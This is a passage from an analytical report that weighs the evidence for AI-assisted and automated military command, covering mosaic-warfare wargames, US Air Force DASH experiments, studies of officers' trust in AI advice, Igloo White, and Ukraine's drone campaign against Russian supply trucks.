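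The teams' forces had roughly equal capability overall. The traditional team commanded the large ships, aircraft and ground units that the Pentagon's existing plans would produce, and planned much as staffs do today. The mosaic team had many small units as well as some traditional ones. Its command cell set the strategy. Its three planning cells each typed their tasks into a simplified version of the proposed control system, which ran the bidding process and offered three courses of action. Players who disliked all three had to change the tasks and run the system again, because they could not write their own plan.

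Neither team faced a live opponent. The organizers scripted the enemy's moves and decided during play whether to adjust them. Each turn represented two to six hours of war and consisted of all the actions a team wanted to carry out at once. Each team or planning cell took its turns at its own pace. A deterministic computer model calculated the results, so the organizers could rerun a turn later to see what a different choice would have done.

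The mosaic cells planned faster than the traditional team, varied less in their planning times, and carried out more actions at once. Clark and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the control system. Players regarded its proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment, while the traditional team had to assign every unit and work out the tactics itself.

In the third game, both teams tried to overwhelm the enemy with simultaneous attacks across the region. The traditional team lost so much of its small, expensive force that it had to attack one set of targets after another and never reached its objective. The mosaic team reached its objective after two of the game's three phases. It lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its total losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

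### What the wargames leave open

The organizers changed the force and the planning method at the same time, so the games can't show which one made the difference.

| | Planned by a human staff | Planned with the control system |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional force | Traditional team | Not tested |
| Mosaic force | Not tested | Mosaic team |

The mosaic team may have won the third game mainly because it could absorb its losses, and a human staff with the same cheap units might have won too. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the traditional team might have planned faster with software to predict how a group of units would perform.

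The mosaic side also had more people, which may have let it consider more tasks. The difference in size could also have helped the traditional team, because fewer people had to agree.

The games assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomy. They included jamming, but every unit could exchange data with the others through a translation system, a generous assumption given the American services' long trouble with kill-box software. The scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so the traditional units could mostly rely on their own supplies, and transport brought whatever else the teams needed. These assumptions remove several obstacles that skeptics consider decisive, and they favor whichever side plans faster.

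Because the enemy followed a script, the games could not test whether a mosaic force confuses its opponent. The units in the mosaic team's groups could form far more kill chains than the traditional team's units could, but no opponent had to work out which ones they would use. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a live opponent for future games.

The third game also gives skeptics some support. Returning players on the traditional team assumed that their subordinates would practice mission command, which let the team concentrate on the overall plan, and the gap in simultaneous actions narrowed. Delegation seems to have partly substituted for the software. It stopped helping as the fighting intensified and losses grew. The team went back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth. Advocates can fairly say that delegation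 failed when the team needed it most. But nobody played the subordinates, so the game was a weak test of what good subordinates could have done.

### One operator and a hundred robots

DARPA tested a related idea with real machines in its Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. In the program's final exercise in 2021, one operator supervised a swarm of more than a hundred small drones and ground robots at an Army urban training site. The operator chose preset tactics, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned robots to carry them out.

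Preset tactics matter because an operator's attention is limited. If each of 100 robots needed 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, the operator would have to fit 50 minutes of work into each ten-minute period. If the operator instead directed ten groups that each needed 30 seconds, the work would take five minutes.

The roboticist Julie Adams and her colleagues estimated that the operator's workload often crossed the threshold for overload during the exercise, but the operator still completed the missions. The result shows that one person can direct a large swarm with the help of machine control, though with little attention to spare. However, the robots were not under fire from a capable enemy, and the operator did not decide which missions were worth attempting.

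### The Air Force's planning experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each experiment covers a small part of command and control, which the Air Force divides into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Programmers watch battle managers work, spend about two weeks writing software to help them, and then measure how the crews perform with and without it.

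The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Two officials described the results quite differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the group running the experiments, gave figures to DefenseScoop, and Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative in that group, spoke to the magazine behind The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

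| | Ohlund | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16 times as fast as people | 8 seconds against 16 minutes, or 120 times as fast |
| Number of options | 30 times as many | 10 against 3 |
| Quality | Errors at about the human rate | Some options were not viable |

The two speeds may measure different things. The software made its recommendations in less than ten seconds, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). If a battle manager then took about 50 seconds to choose one, the whole decision would take about a minute instead of 16 minutes, which would match Ohlund's figure. The battle manager would then account for most of the remaining time, but removing that person would save less than a minute.

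Programs from two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could read them all, so the software ranked them. Ohlund also said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Of 6,000 recommendations, 1,800 would be bad at the 70 percent rate and 600 at 90 percent. Claude described software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

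The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the strongest result for machine planning. The software had to devise whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), reports that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best program's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human plans.

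The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. If seven equally good programs each had an 85 percent chance of producing a valid plan and each wrote 30 plans, the highest scorer would average about 93 percent by luck alone. That 8-point advantage is too small to explain a gap of 49 points.

Lack of training better explains part of the gap. The scenario combined weapons from several services in a way that Air Force training does not usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). A sergeant at the July experiment had already told DefenseScoop that he wasn't trained to make full use of other services' systems. Better-trained crews might narrow the gap. But staff in a mosaic force would constantly face unfamiliar combinations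 of weapons, so advocates would expect software to be most useful there.

The share of valid plans may also understate how well the human crews did, since a commander needs only one good plan. If a crew offers three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86 percent of the time, though the commander still has to recognize it.

The organizers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Validity is also judged before anyone carries out a plan, and a valid plan may still fail against an enemy who reacts. One lieutenant who took part called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Henley reports that the organizers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

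In May 2026 the Air Force linked three programs from different companies. One identified what the sensors had found, the next matched weapons to it, and the last wrote courses of action. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) said that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The extra week of practice may explain part of the gain. Linking programs also lets errors build up. If each of three programs were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

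Ohlund compares the battle managers to staff officers, who lack the authority to order a space or cyber operation but prepare the options for a general. He wants computers to do that preparation. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a later experiment that put a Space Force officer in charge of a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the experiment said workload data showed that operators from both services faced the same problem, too much complex information in too little time. These are good reasons to give staffs better software, but the Air Force has not used the experiments to ask whether the general is necessary.

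Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compare three designs for small staffs that work with AI agents, which they call Networked, Relational and Adaptive. They judge the Adaptive design the most effective and resilient, and conclude that smaller staffs generate better options more quickly than large traditional ones. But they want people to verify the software's recommendations and take over if the networks fail. Because they compare ways of organizing people around AI, their study provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

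### Officers who accept bad advice

Faster planning helps little if the staff stops noticing bad plans. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a planning system then based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and discovered the flaw half an hour into the game. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

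In another exercise that month, Army strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the instructor thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot infer something that nobody has mentioned. The exercise is poor evidence for this, because the students missed Taiwan too. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did change its advice in at least one important respect.

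Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer models may write better plans, but staff could then see less reason to check them and become less careful.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people accept bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile ten times, with 7 or 10 seconds each time. In most cases, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

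In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both rates are far below the 60 to 80 percent that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite from other research. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, a sensible reason to trust it more.

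Part of the difference may come from skill. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to follow a machine. But the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers think training in decision-making and AI may have helped, though they could not test this directly.

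Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they counted 516. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44 percent of those rounds, would have had only about 519 trials with AI advice in total. The researchers therefore seem to have included many trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

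Keeping a person in charge prevents some errors but adds others, partly because distrust of a machine can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues note that the *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

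The West Point experiment tested decision support on a simple task that came with a guide to the right answer. A commander reviewing a campaign plan has no such guide and may be tired, frightened or short of time. The cadets' results make it seem less likely that officers will always defer to machines, but they don't show how carefully a staff would review a plan after reviewing dozens of others that day.

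### Whether any test supports automated command

People kept the final decision in all of these tests. The West Point experiment and the July 2025 weapon-matching trial tested decision support. The mosaic wargames, the robot swarm and the later Air Force experiments came closer to machine control because software proposed whole plans or assigned units to tasks, but none let a machine set the tasks and approve its own plan.

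The mosaic wargames come closest to supporting automated command. The players tended to accept the control system's plans "without significant question or analysis", and they relied heavily on a single score it gave each plan, although the score did not truly measure the force's capability. The organizers regarded this ready acceptance as a weakness, but an advocate could argue that if human review changed so little, removing it would have saved time and lost nothing.

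But the players had little to review, because the control system used very simplified data and could not explain its plans in the detail that some players asked for. Their acceptance shows how readily people approve a machine's plan, which supports Hill and Gerras, but it doesn't show that the plans deserved approval. The players also made the larger choices themselves. In the third game, the mosaic team chose its strategy without the control system. It first spread its attacks across the region, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and then spread out again to stop the enemy from recovering.

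A direct test would give two teams the same force and the same software. People would set the tasks and approve the plans on one team, and the software would do both on the other. Both teams would face a live enemy, broken communication links and limited supplies. If automated command raised the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 390 games under each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No human staff could play that many full wargames. Computers could simulate them with software in place of the staff and the enemy, but the result would then depend on how well the software imitated both.

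## Igloo White and later attempts to automate the path from sensor to weapon

Nobody has directly tested automated command, but since the 1960s the United States has spent heavily on computer systems that link sensors to weapons, and it has used some of them in war. The earliest was Igloo White, which used electronic sensors to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail from late 1967 to the end of 1972. The trail was a network of roads and paths through the forests of southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and ordered the system against the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

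### How Igloo White worked

Aircraft dropped the sensors beside known roads in strings of five or six. Acoustic sensors, some of which hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes, picked up engines and voices. The most common type, a seismic sensor with an antenna shaped like a weed, stuck in the ground like a dart and detected vibrations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. That figure probably counts every sensor dropped during the war, because the batteries ran down after a few weeks. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, reports a field of more than 800 sensors in the dry season of 1970–71.

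The sensors' signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM 360-65 computers there, the most powerful then available, collated the data. *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin 1968), an Air Force report from the system's first months, describes four officers, most of them lieutenants, who each received a printed sheet of numbers every five minutes and looked for a pattern that might be a convoy.

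Suppose two sensors are 850 meters apart on a road, and the second reacts three minutes after the first. The trucks are then moving at 17 kilometers an hour and should reach a point five kilometers farther on in about 18 minutes. The length of time each sensor stays active gives a rough count of the trucks. An officer would pass these estimates to an airborne command post, which could send a pilot to look for the convoy and call in an attack. Strike aircraft sometimes arrived within five minutes. Under a later method called Commando Bolt, fighter-bomber crews attacked map coordinates calculated from the sensor signals and did not have to see the trucks.

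In today's terms, Igloo White was a decision support system. Its computers sorted the signals, an officer judged whether the numbers indicated trucks, and the command post decided whether they justified sending an aircraft. The Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that ran most of the American air war, regarded Igloo White as one more source of intelligence and kept control of the strikes.

### Why the trucks kept getting through

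Between December 1967 and March 24, 1968, the center reported 3,964 possible convoys. Pilots confirmed 446 of them, or 11 percent, and attacked 370. Gatlin explains why 1,114 reports went unconfirmed in January 1968.

| Reason | Reports |
|---|---|
| Strikes or other operations already under way in the area | 432 |
| The pilot saw nothing | 374 |
| Bad weather | 155 |
| No aircraft free, or aircraft sent to a better target | 153 |

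More than half of these reports were not acted on because aircraft were busy or the area was already under attack. Faster analysis would have added to a list of targets that was already too long. An unconfirmed report could still be right, since a pilot searching a forest at night could easily miss a convoy. The reports also came from the system's first months, and it later improved. General William McBride, who had once run the center, thought that by the dry season of 1970–71 it was locating trucks in less than five minutes.

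But the information was often poor, even when it arrived quickly. Thunder, exploding bombs and animals, especially frogs, set off the sensors. Officers seldom learned whether their reports had been right, and Gatlin found that this made them less willing to report anything. The Navy aircraft that dropped many of the early sensors missed the intended spot by an average of 262 to 715 meters along the line of flight, depending on the period. Errors of that size could make the predictions wrong. If the second sensor in the example had landed 400 meters too far along the road, a convoy moving at 25 kilometers an hour would appear to be moving at 17, and it would pass the predicted point about six minutes early.

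The North Vietnamese also worked against the system by destroying sensors, driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees to fool devices that detected human sweat. At the height of the bombing they were building one or two miles of new road a day, much of it under cover, so sensors beside the known roads missed a good deal of the traffic. They also learned to run convoys in the late afternoon, after the daytime aircraft had left for the ground crews' shift change and before the night patrols arrived. Better scheduling software might have closed that gap between patrols, but it would not have found the hidden roads.

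Sensors could place a convoy only within a stretch of road, so aircraft scattered small bombs over the whole stretch. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief at the end of the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had killed "a single truck". The deadliest weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, a slow aircraft that found most of its own targets, using night cameras and a crew to interpret them. It received credit for 12,741 trucks in 1970–71, about 60 percent of that season's total.

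### How many trucks

The Seventh Air Force reported destroying or damaging very large numbers of trucks, but few people outside it accepted the figures. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most American officials discounted them by about 30 percent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent, using a formula that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

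| Dry season | Claimed | Less 30 percent | Less 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said that the claims at times added up to twice as many trucks as the enemy had. When gunship crews videotaped their attacks, analysts could verify no more than half of the reported hits, partly because fires and explosions blinded the cameras. The published totals also don't show how many of those trucks Igloo White had found.

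The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the Air Force's claims of trucks destroyed. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, and concluded that they were at least a reasonable starting point. His comparison leaves out trucks that were only damaged, which the seasonal totals include. But Nalty reports that North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. Its orders rose in 1971, and most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before its March 1972 offensive, so it may have ordered them to prepare for that attack as much as to replace losses.

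Estimates of the supplies that got through were no more reliable. For the 1970–71 season, the Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7 percent of the 60,158 tons entering Laos had survived the journey. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Over the 203-day campaign, the first estimate works out to about 35 tons a day and the second to about 74. The Seventh Air Force's own analysts had earlier judged that the enemy needed 43 tons a day for normal operations, so the two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether the campaign was leaving the enemy short of supplies.

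The CIA dismissed this accounting as a "numbers game" and proposed to judge the campaign by what the enemy could still do in South Vietnam. On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of the tanks had traveled the whole trail without Igloo White detecting them. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who investigated the failure, concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

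According to Nalty, setting up the system cost $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment and another $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. His two accounts of the running costs are hard to reconcile. In one passage he puts them at about $200 million a year, or roughly $1 billion over five years, but in another he says that operating the system cost at least as much as creating it. The total was therefore about $3 billion by the first account and more than $4 billion by the second, in the money of the time.

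Igloo White failed mainly in sensing and in assessing damage. Nalty adds a strategic reason, that bombing supply routes works best against an army that has to keep fighting, and North Vietnam could usually avoid battle until it had stockpiled enough supplies. The remedy he describes was simultaneous pressure from ground forces. Whether to apply that pressure was a choice about aims and acceptable losses, and Washington, which was withdrawing its troops, had already decided against it.

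### Four later programs

DARPA began Assault Breaker in 1978 to stop Soviet tank columns far behind the front. An airborne radar would track the columns and guide missiles toward them, and each missile would release small weapons that homed in on individual tanks. In a 1982 test, five of these weapons hit five parked tanks. The Army and the Air Force had different priorities and developed the main parts separately, as a radar aircraft and an Army missile. Both parts worked in the 1991 war against Iraq. The complete system never entered service because the Army and the Air Force did not integrate the parts and, to some extent, because they had other weapons to pay for.

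In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that could drive off within minutes. Coalition aircraft patrolled the launch areas every night, which removed most of the flight time, and their crews had authority to attack. The crews saw 42 launches but could find the launcher well enough to drop bombs in only eight cases. They claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers during the war, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official study published in 1993, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the targets were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. As in Laos, the failure was in detecting and identifying targets. The patrols may still have helped by forcing Iraqi crews to hide and fire less often.

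In 2003 the US Army began developing Future Combat Systems, a family of light vehicles, robots and sensors on a single network. The vehicles would have less armor than tanks, and their crews were supposed to survive by finding the enemy first. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2008 that only two of the program's 44 critical technologies were as mature as they should have been at the start. The planned software had nearly tripled, to about 95 million lines of code. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the vehicle program in 2009, after the Army had spent, by most counts, $18 billion to $20 billion. He also doubted that information could replace armor against roadside bombs. The main problems were integration, money and overconfidence in what the sensors would detect.

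The Pentagon began joint all-domain command and control, an effort to link the services, in about 2019. In 2020 the GAO found that the Air Force had started its part without firm requirements, a cost estimate or a plan for maturing the technology. In April 2025 the GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no overall framework for guiding spending or measuring progress. Parts of the project clearly work, and Maven linked many steps of targeting during the Iran war. The auditors criticized integration and the management of money. The services' 16-year struggle to share a kill box between their computers suggests how slow integration can be.

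Slow decisions by commanders were not the main obstacle in any of these programs. This helps the skeptics, but less than it might seem to, because a system that cannot find launchers provides no test of whether people approve strikes quickly enough.

### Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply trucks

Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian trucks is the best reason to doubt that Igloo White's failures will recur. The setting is similar because Russia supplies its armies in southern Ukraine largely by road. The main route, which Ukrainians call the M-14 and the Russian authorities call the R-280, runs from Rostov-on-Don along the coast to Crimea.

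A common weapon in the campaign is the Hornet, a jam-resistant drone that costs about $5,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* reports that software on such drones can spot a truck and home in on it without an operator. Because the sensor and the weapon are in the same aircraft, the drone doesn't need much of the path that Igloo White ran through relay planes, computers and a command post. The truck's movement also matters less because the drone can see it until impact.

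ACLED, a group that collects data on armed conflicts, finds that the campaign developed in phases. In January and February, Ukraine attacked radars, air defenses and depots, mainly in Crimea. This made it easier to attack vehicles, and such attacks rose from 11 in March to 30 in April. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov then announced a "logistics lockdown" intended to weaken Russian units before they could attack.

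By late May the occupation authorities had closed the highway to civilian traffic, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones now reach so deep that Russia closed its main highway* (2026). Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said traffic fell 71 percent in two weeks, from about 3,800 trucks a day to 1,100. He also said the Russian command closed the road to its own military supplies on June 7, though he told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that this was not a complete blockade.

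Counting the trucks is still difficult. The Ukrainian defense ministry's tally reached nearly 500 hits a day in late May, or about 15,000 a month at that rate. But Axe (2026), in *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare*, reports 770 hits in all of September and calls that the highest monthly figure of the year. Clément Molin, an analyst cited in The Insider, counted just over 500 strikes on trucks and other vehicles between the beginning of May and June 20, or about ten a day. The ministry probably counts vehicles of every kind along the entire front, while Axe and Molin seem to count attacks on the supply routes. Comparing the ministry's 500 a day with the 3,800 trucks on one highway would greatly overstate the damage there.

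Even by the lower figures, the campaign was effective. If only one drone in ten hit a truck, September's 770 hits would have used about $39 million worth of Hornet drones, a small sum compared with the cost of Igloo White. Drone video can also show whether a particular attack hit its target. Drones have therefore improved both sensing and damage assessment, at least for trucks in the open. Searching a forest like the one in Laos would be harder.

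Some evidence of the effects does not depend on Ukrainian counts. Filling stations in Crimea limited drivers to 20 liters of gasoline a day in late May, and many stations ran out, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones disrupt land corridor to occupied Crimea, triggering fuel shortage* (2026). This evidence is closer to the test the CIA proposed in Vietnam, but a civilian shortage does not prove that the army was also short of fuel, and Ukraine's attacks on refineries may have contributed to the shortage.

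A 71 percent fall in traffic on one highway doesn't mean that Russian supplies fell by as much, because many of the trucks moved to other roads. North Vietnam had also relied on alternative routes. Russian commanders also sent out convoys with as many as four gun trucks, but Axe's September figure was still up from 630 in August. The detours are vulnerable too. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes trucks queuing at a pontoon bridge beside the damaged Chongar bridge, where drones could easily hit them. Since early October, Ukraine has also struck at least six bridges in Russia's Rostov region and near the border town of Novoazovsk, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Strikes at Least Six Bridges Along Russia’s Key Logistics Route* (2026).

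In June Mykola Bielieskov, an adviser at Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, told the German broadcaster DW that Ukraine was still a long way from fully controlling the supply routes. If it did control them, he said, Russian troops in the south would feel differently. Ukraine has one advantage the Americans lacked in Laos, because Russia is trying to advance and an army that keeps attacking cannot easily save up supplies.

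### Who decides in the truck campaign

Published accounts of the campaign do not make clear who approves each strike. An operator can watch the video and choose the truck while the link to the drone holds, but if the link fails, the drone may select a truck itself, which is a form of local autonomy. Letting the drone choose becomes harder to justify as Russian convoys move onto back roads. Most trucks on a highway closed to civilians are probably military, but a truck that the software detects on a village road may belong to a farmer.

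The campaign's larger decisions included choosing supply trucks over other targets, spending the first two months on air defenses, and adding bridges on the Russian side of the border as targets in the autumn. No report suggests that software made these choices, and a staff had weeks to make each of them. The fastest recorded Russian response, abandoning the main highway, took about two weeks.

Ukraine's successful campaign against trucks weakens the argument that Igloo White shows automated targeting will always disappoint. It does less to support automated command, because the machines found and hit the trucks, while people appear to have set the campaign's aims and stages.

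## Who gains from claims that war will move at machine speed

Many people who forecast war at machine speed would gain if governments believed them. Amir Husain, for example, headed an AI company when he and a co-author wrote about hyperwar in 2017. Skeptics point to such interests to explain why people keep making these forecasts after projects like Igloo White disappoint.

An incentive can inflate a forecast even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten companies each estimate how many times faster their software would make a headquarters. The true answer is 3 for all of them, but each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 5. The highest estimate will average about 4.6, so if the Pentagon buys from the company that made it, it will usually be disappointed. Economists call this the winner's curse. Forecasts about a war in 2035 are especially prone to it because the government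 has to spend the money long before anyone can check them.

| Who | What they gain | What would suggest inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms | Contracts | Buyers cannot reproduce the advertised speed in their own trials |
| Investors | Higher valuations | Forecasts grow before each funding round while test results stay the same |
| Research agencies | Larger budgets | Successive programs promise the same ability, and nobody tests what the last one achieved |
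| Academics | Grants | Proposals promise military speed that the published results never measure |
| Military services | Money and new roles | A service finds large gains only in systems that it would run |
| Politicians | Credit for cheap victories | Promised savings leave out training, supply and losses |

### Software firms and their investors

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, explains why these investors reward large promises. About 6 percent of venture deals produce 60 percent of the returns, and most funds hope to get back three to five times what they invest. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $200 million, and one company has to supply 60 percent of the $600 million,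 the fund's stake in that company must grow to $360 million, or 36 times the original investment. A company that expects to run future wars might grow that much, but one that expects steady sales of a useful planning tool is unlikely to.

Startups also have to make their promises early. Schwarz (2026) points out in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* that investors usually want to see progress within 18 to 24 months. Most of the Pentagon used to take about that long to finalize a single contract. A company may therefore have to impress investors before it has any results from the field, and the investors may sell their shares before anyone learns whether the forecast was right.

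Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has promised "the ability to swiftly win any war we are forced to enter". The data company Palantir told prospective shareholders in 2020 that it was working to become the central operating system for all American defense programs. Among investors, Schwarz pays most attention to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who put money into several military startups. Schmidt also chaired a national commission that in 2021 urged the government to buy AI faster and prepare for new kinds of warfare.

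These examples show a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate. Schwarz does not compare the promises with how the products performed. She says nobody can yet verify most of the promises and some may come true. Much of the lobbying she describes is about how fast the Pentagon buys software, which has little to do with how fast a war will move.

### Research agencies and the academics they fund

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the Pentagon asks universities for research. They started with 46,175 American government funding calls, narrowed them to 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023, and used search software to choose which ones to read closely.

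They found a recurring formula, which they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a method's progress, admit that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to close the gap. For example, a 2021 funding call praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Both past success and remaining problems thus become reasons for more funding.

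DARPA also appealed to a sense of danger when it asked in 2019 for ideas on mosaic warfare to increase American lethality in "an era of eroding dominance". Widder and colleagues object that in 2023 the United States spent more on defense than the next ten countries combined. That comparison doesn't settle whether American dominance is eroding, since a country can outspend its rivals while its lead shrinks.

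DARPA also sponsored the 2020 report on mosaic warfare, so the most detailed case for the idea came from researchers whose sponsor had a stake in it. Clark and colleagues still published the limits of their wargames, including that players readily accepted the software's plans, but a sponsor can also influence research by choosing the question.

Academics have their own reasons to accept an agency's premises. The goal of one call for basic research was to have networks of battlefield devices operate faster than humans can. A researcher who doubted that battles would ever need such speed would have had trouble writing a winning proposal. The Pentagon supplies 42 percent of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, so some departments would find it costly to turn down military work.

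The calls also show how quickly official opinion changed. In 2018 officials wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and in several calls they barred applicants from using it. By 2021 officials were predicting in one call that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. The agency behind that call had a budget to defend, and Widder and colleagues complain that it cited no evidence. But the prediction was probably right, because five years later AI agents already do a good deal of this work.

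The study is a close reading of selected documents and does not count how often the formula appears. It covers what officials asked for, not the grants they awarded or the results. It also does not compare military funding with civilian funding, where a call for cancer research would probably praise recent progress and list unsolved problems too. Widder and colleagues say they are less interested in individual officials' intentions than in how agencies and researchers come to share an agenda.

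### Speed as official policy

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and set formal requirements for speed. The Department of War wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Its AI office must report every month on how fast the main projects deploy software. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Budget officials will review any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

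These rules give officers a reason to use AI and to speak well of it. An officer who concludes that an exercise would work better without AI may lose funding for the next one. Usage is also a poor measure of value, because a staff that repeats a question after getting useless answers records more uses. Good measures of the effect on missions would correct for this. But Hegseth also wants to remove obstacles to rapid fielding, including in testing and certification. If that leads to less testing, the Pentagon will know less about whether the software does what its makers promise.

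The strategy gives no dollar totals, but the budget request that followed in April does. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the previous $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The total defense request was $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the group's money depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

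Most of the $54.6 billion is not for automated command. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's acting comptroller described a nearly identical sum, $53.6 billion, as paying for autonomy, drones and moving supplies under attack. Anyone who cites the $54.6 billion as proof that the Pentagon expects machines to command is misreading it.

The group replaced Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones. According to an opinion article in Defense One, Replicator was struggling by 2025, had no permanent home or steady funding, and drew criticism in Congress for slow progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and then asked for far more money. This resembles the "one small problem" pattern on a much larger scale. But the program may really have failed for lack of money, and the war in Ukraine had given the Pentagon good reasons to want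 more drones.

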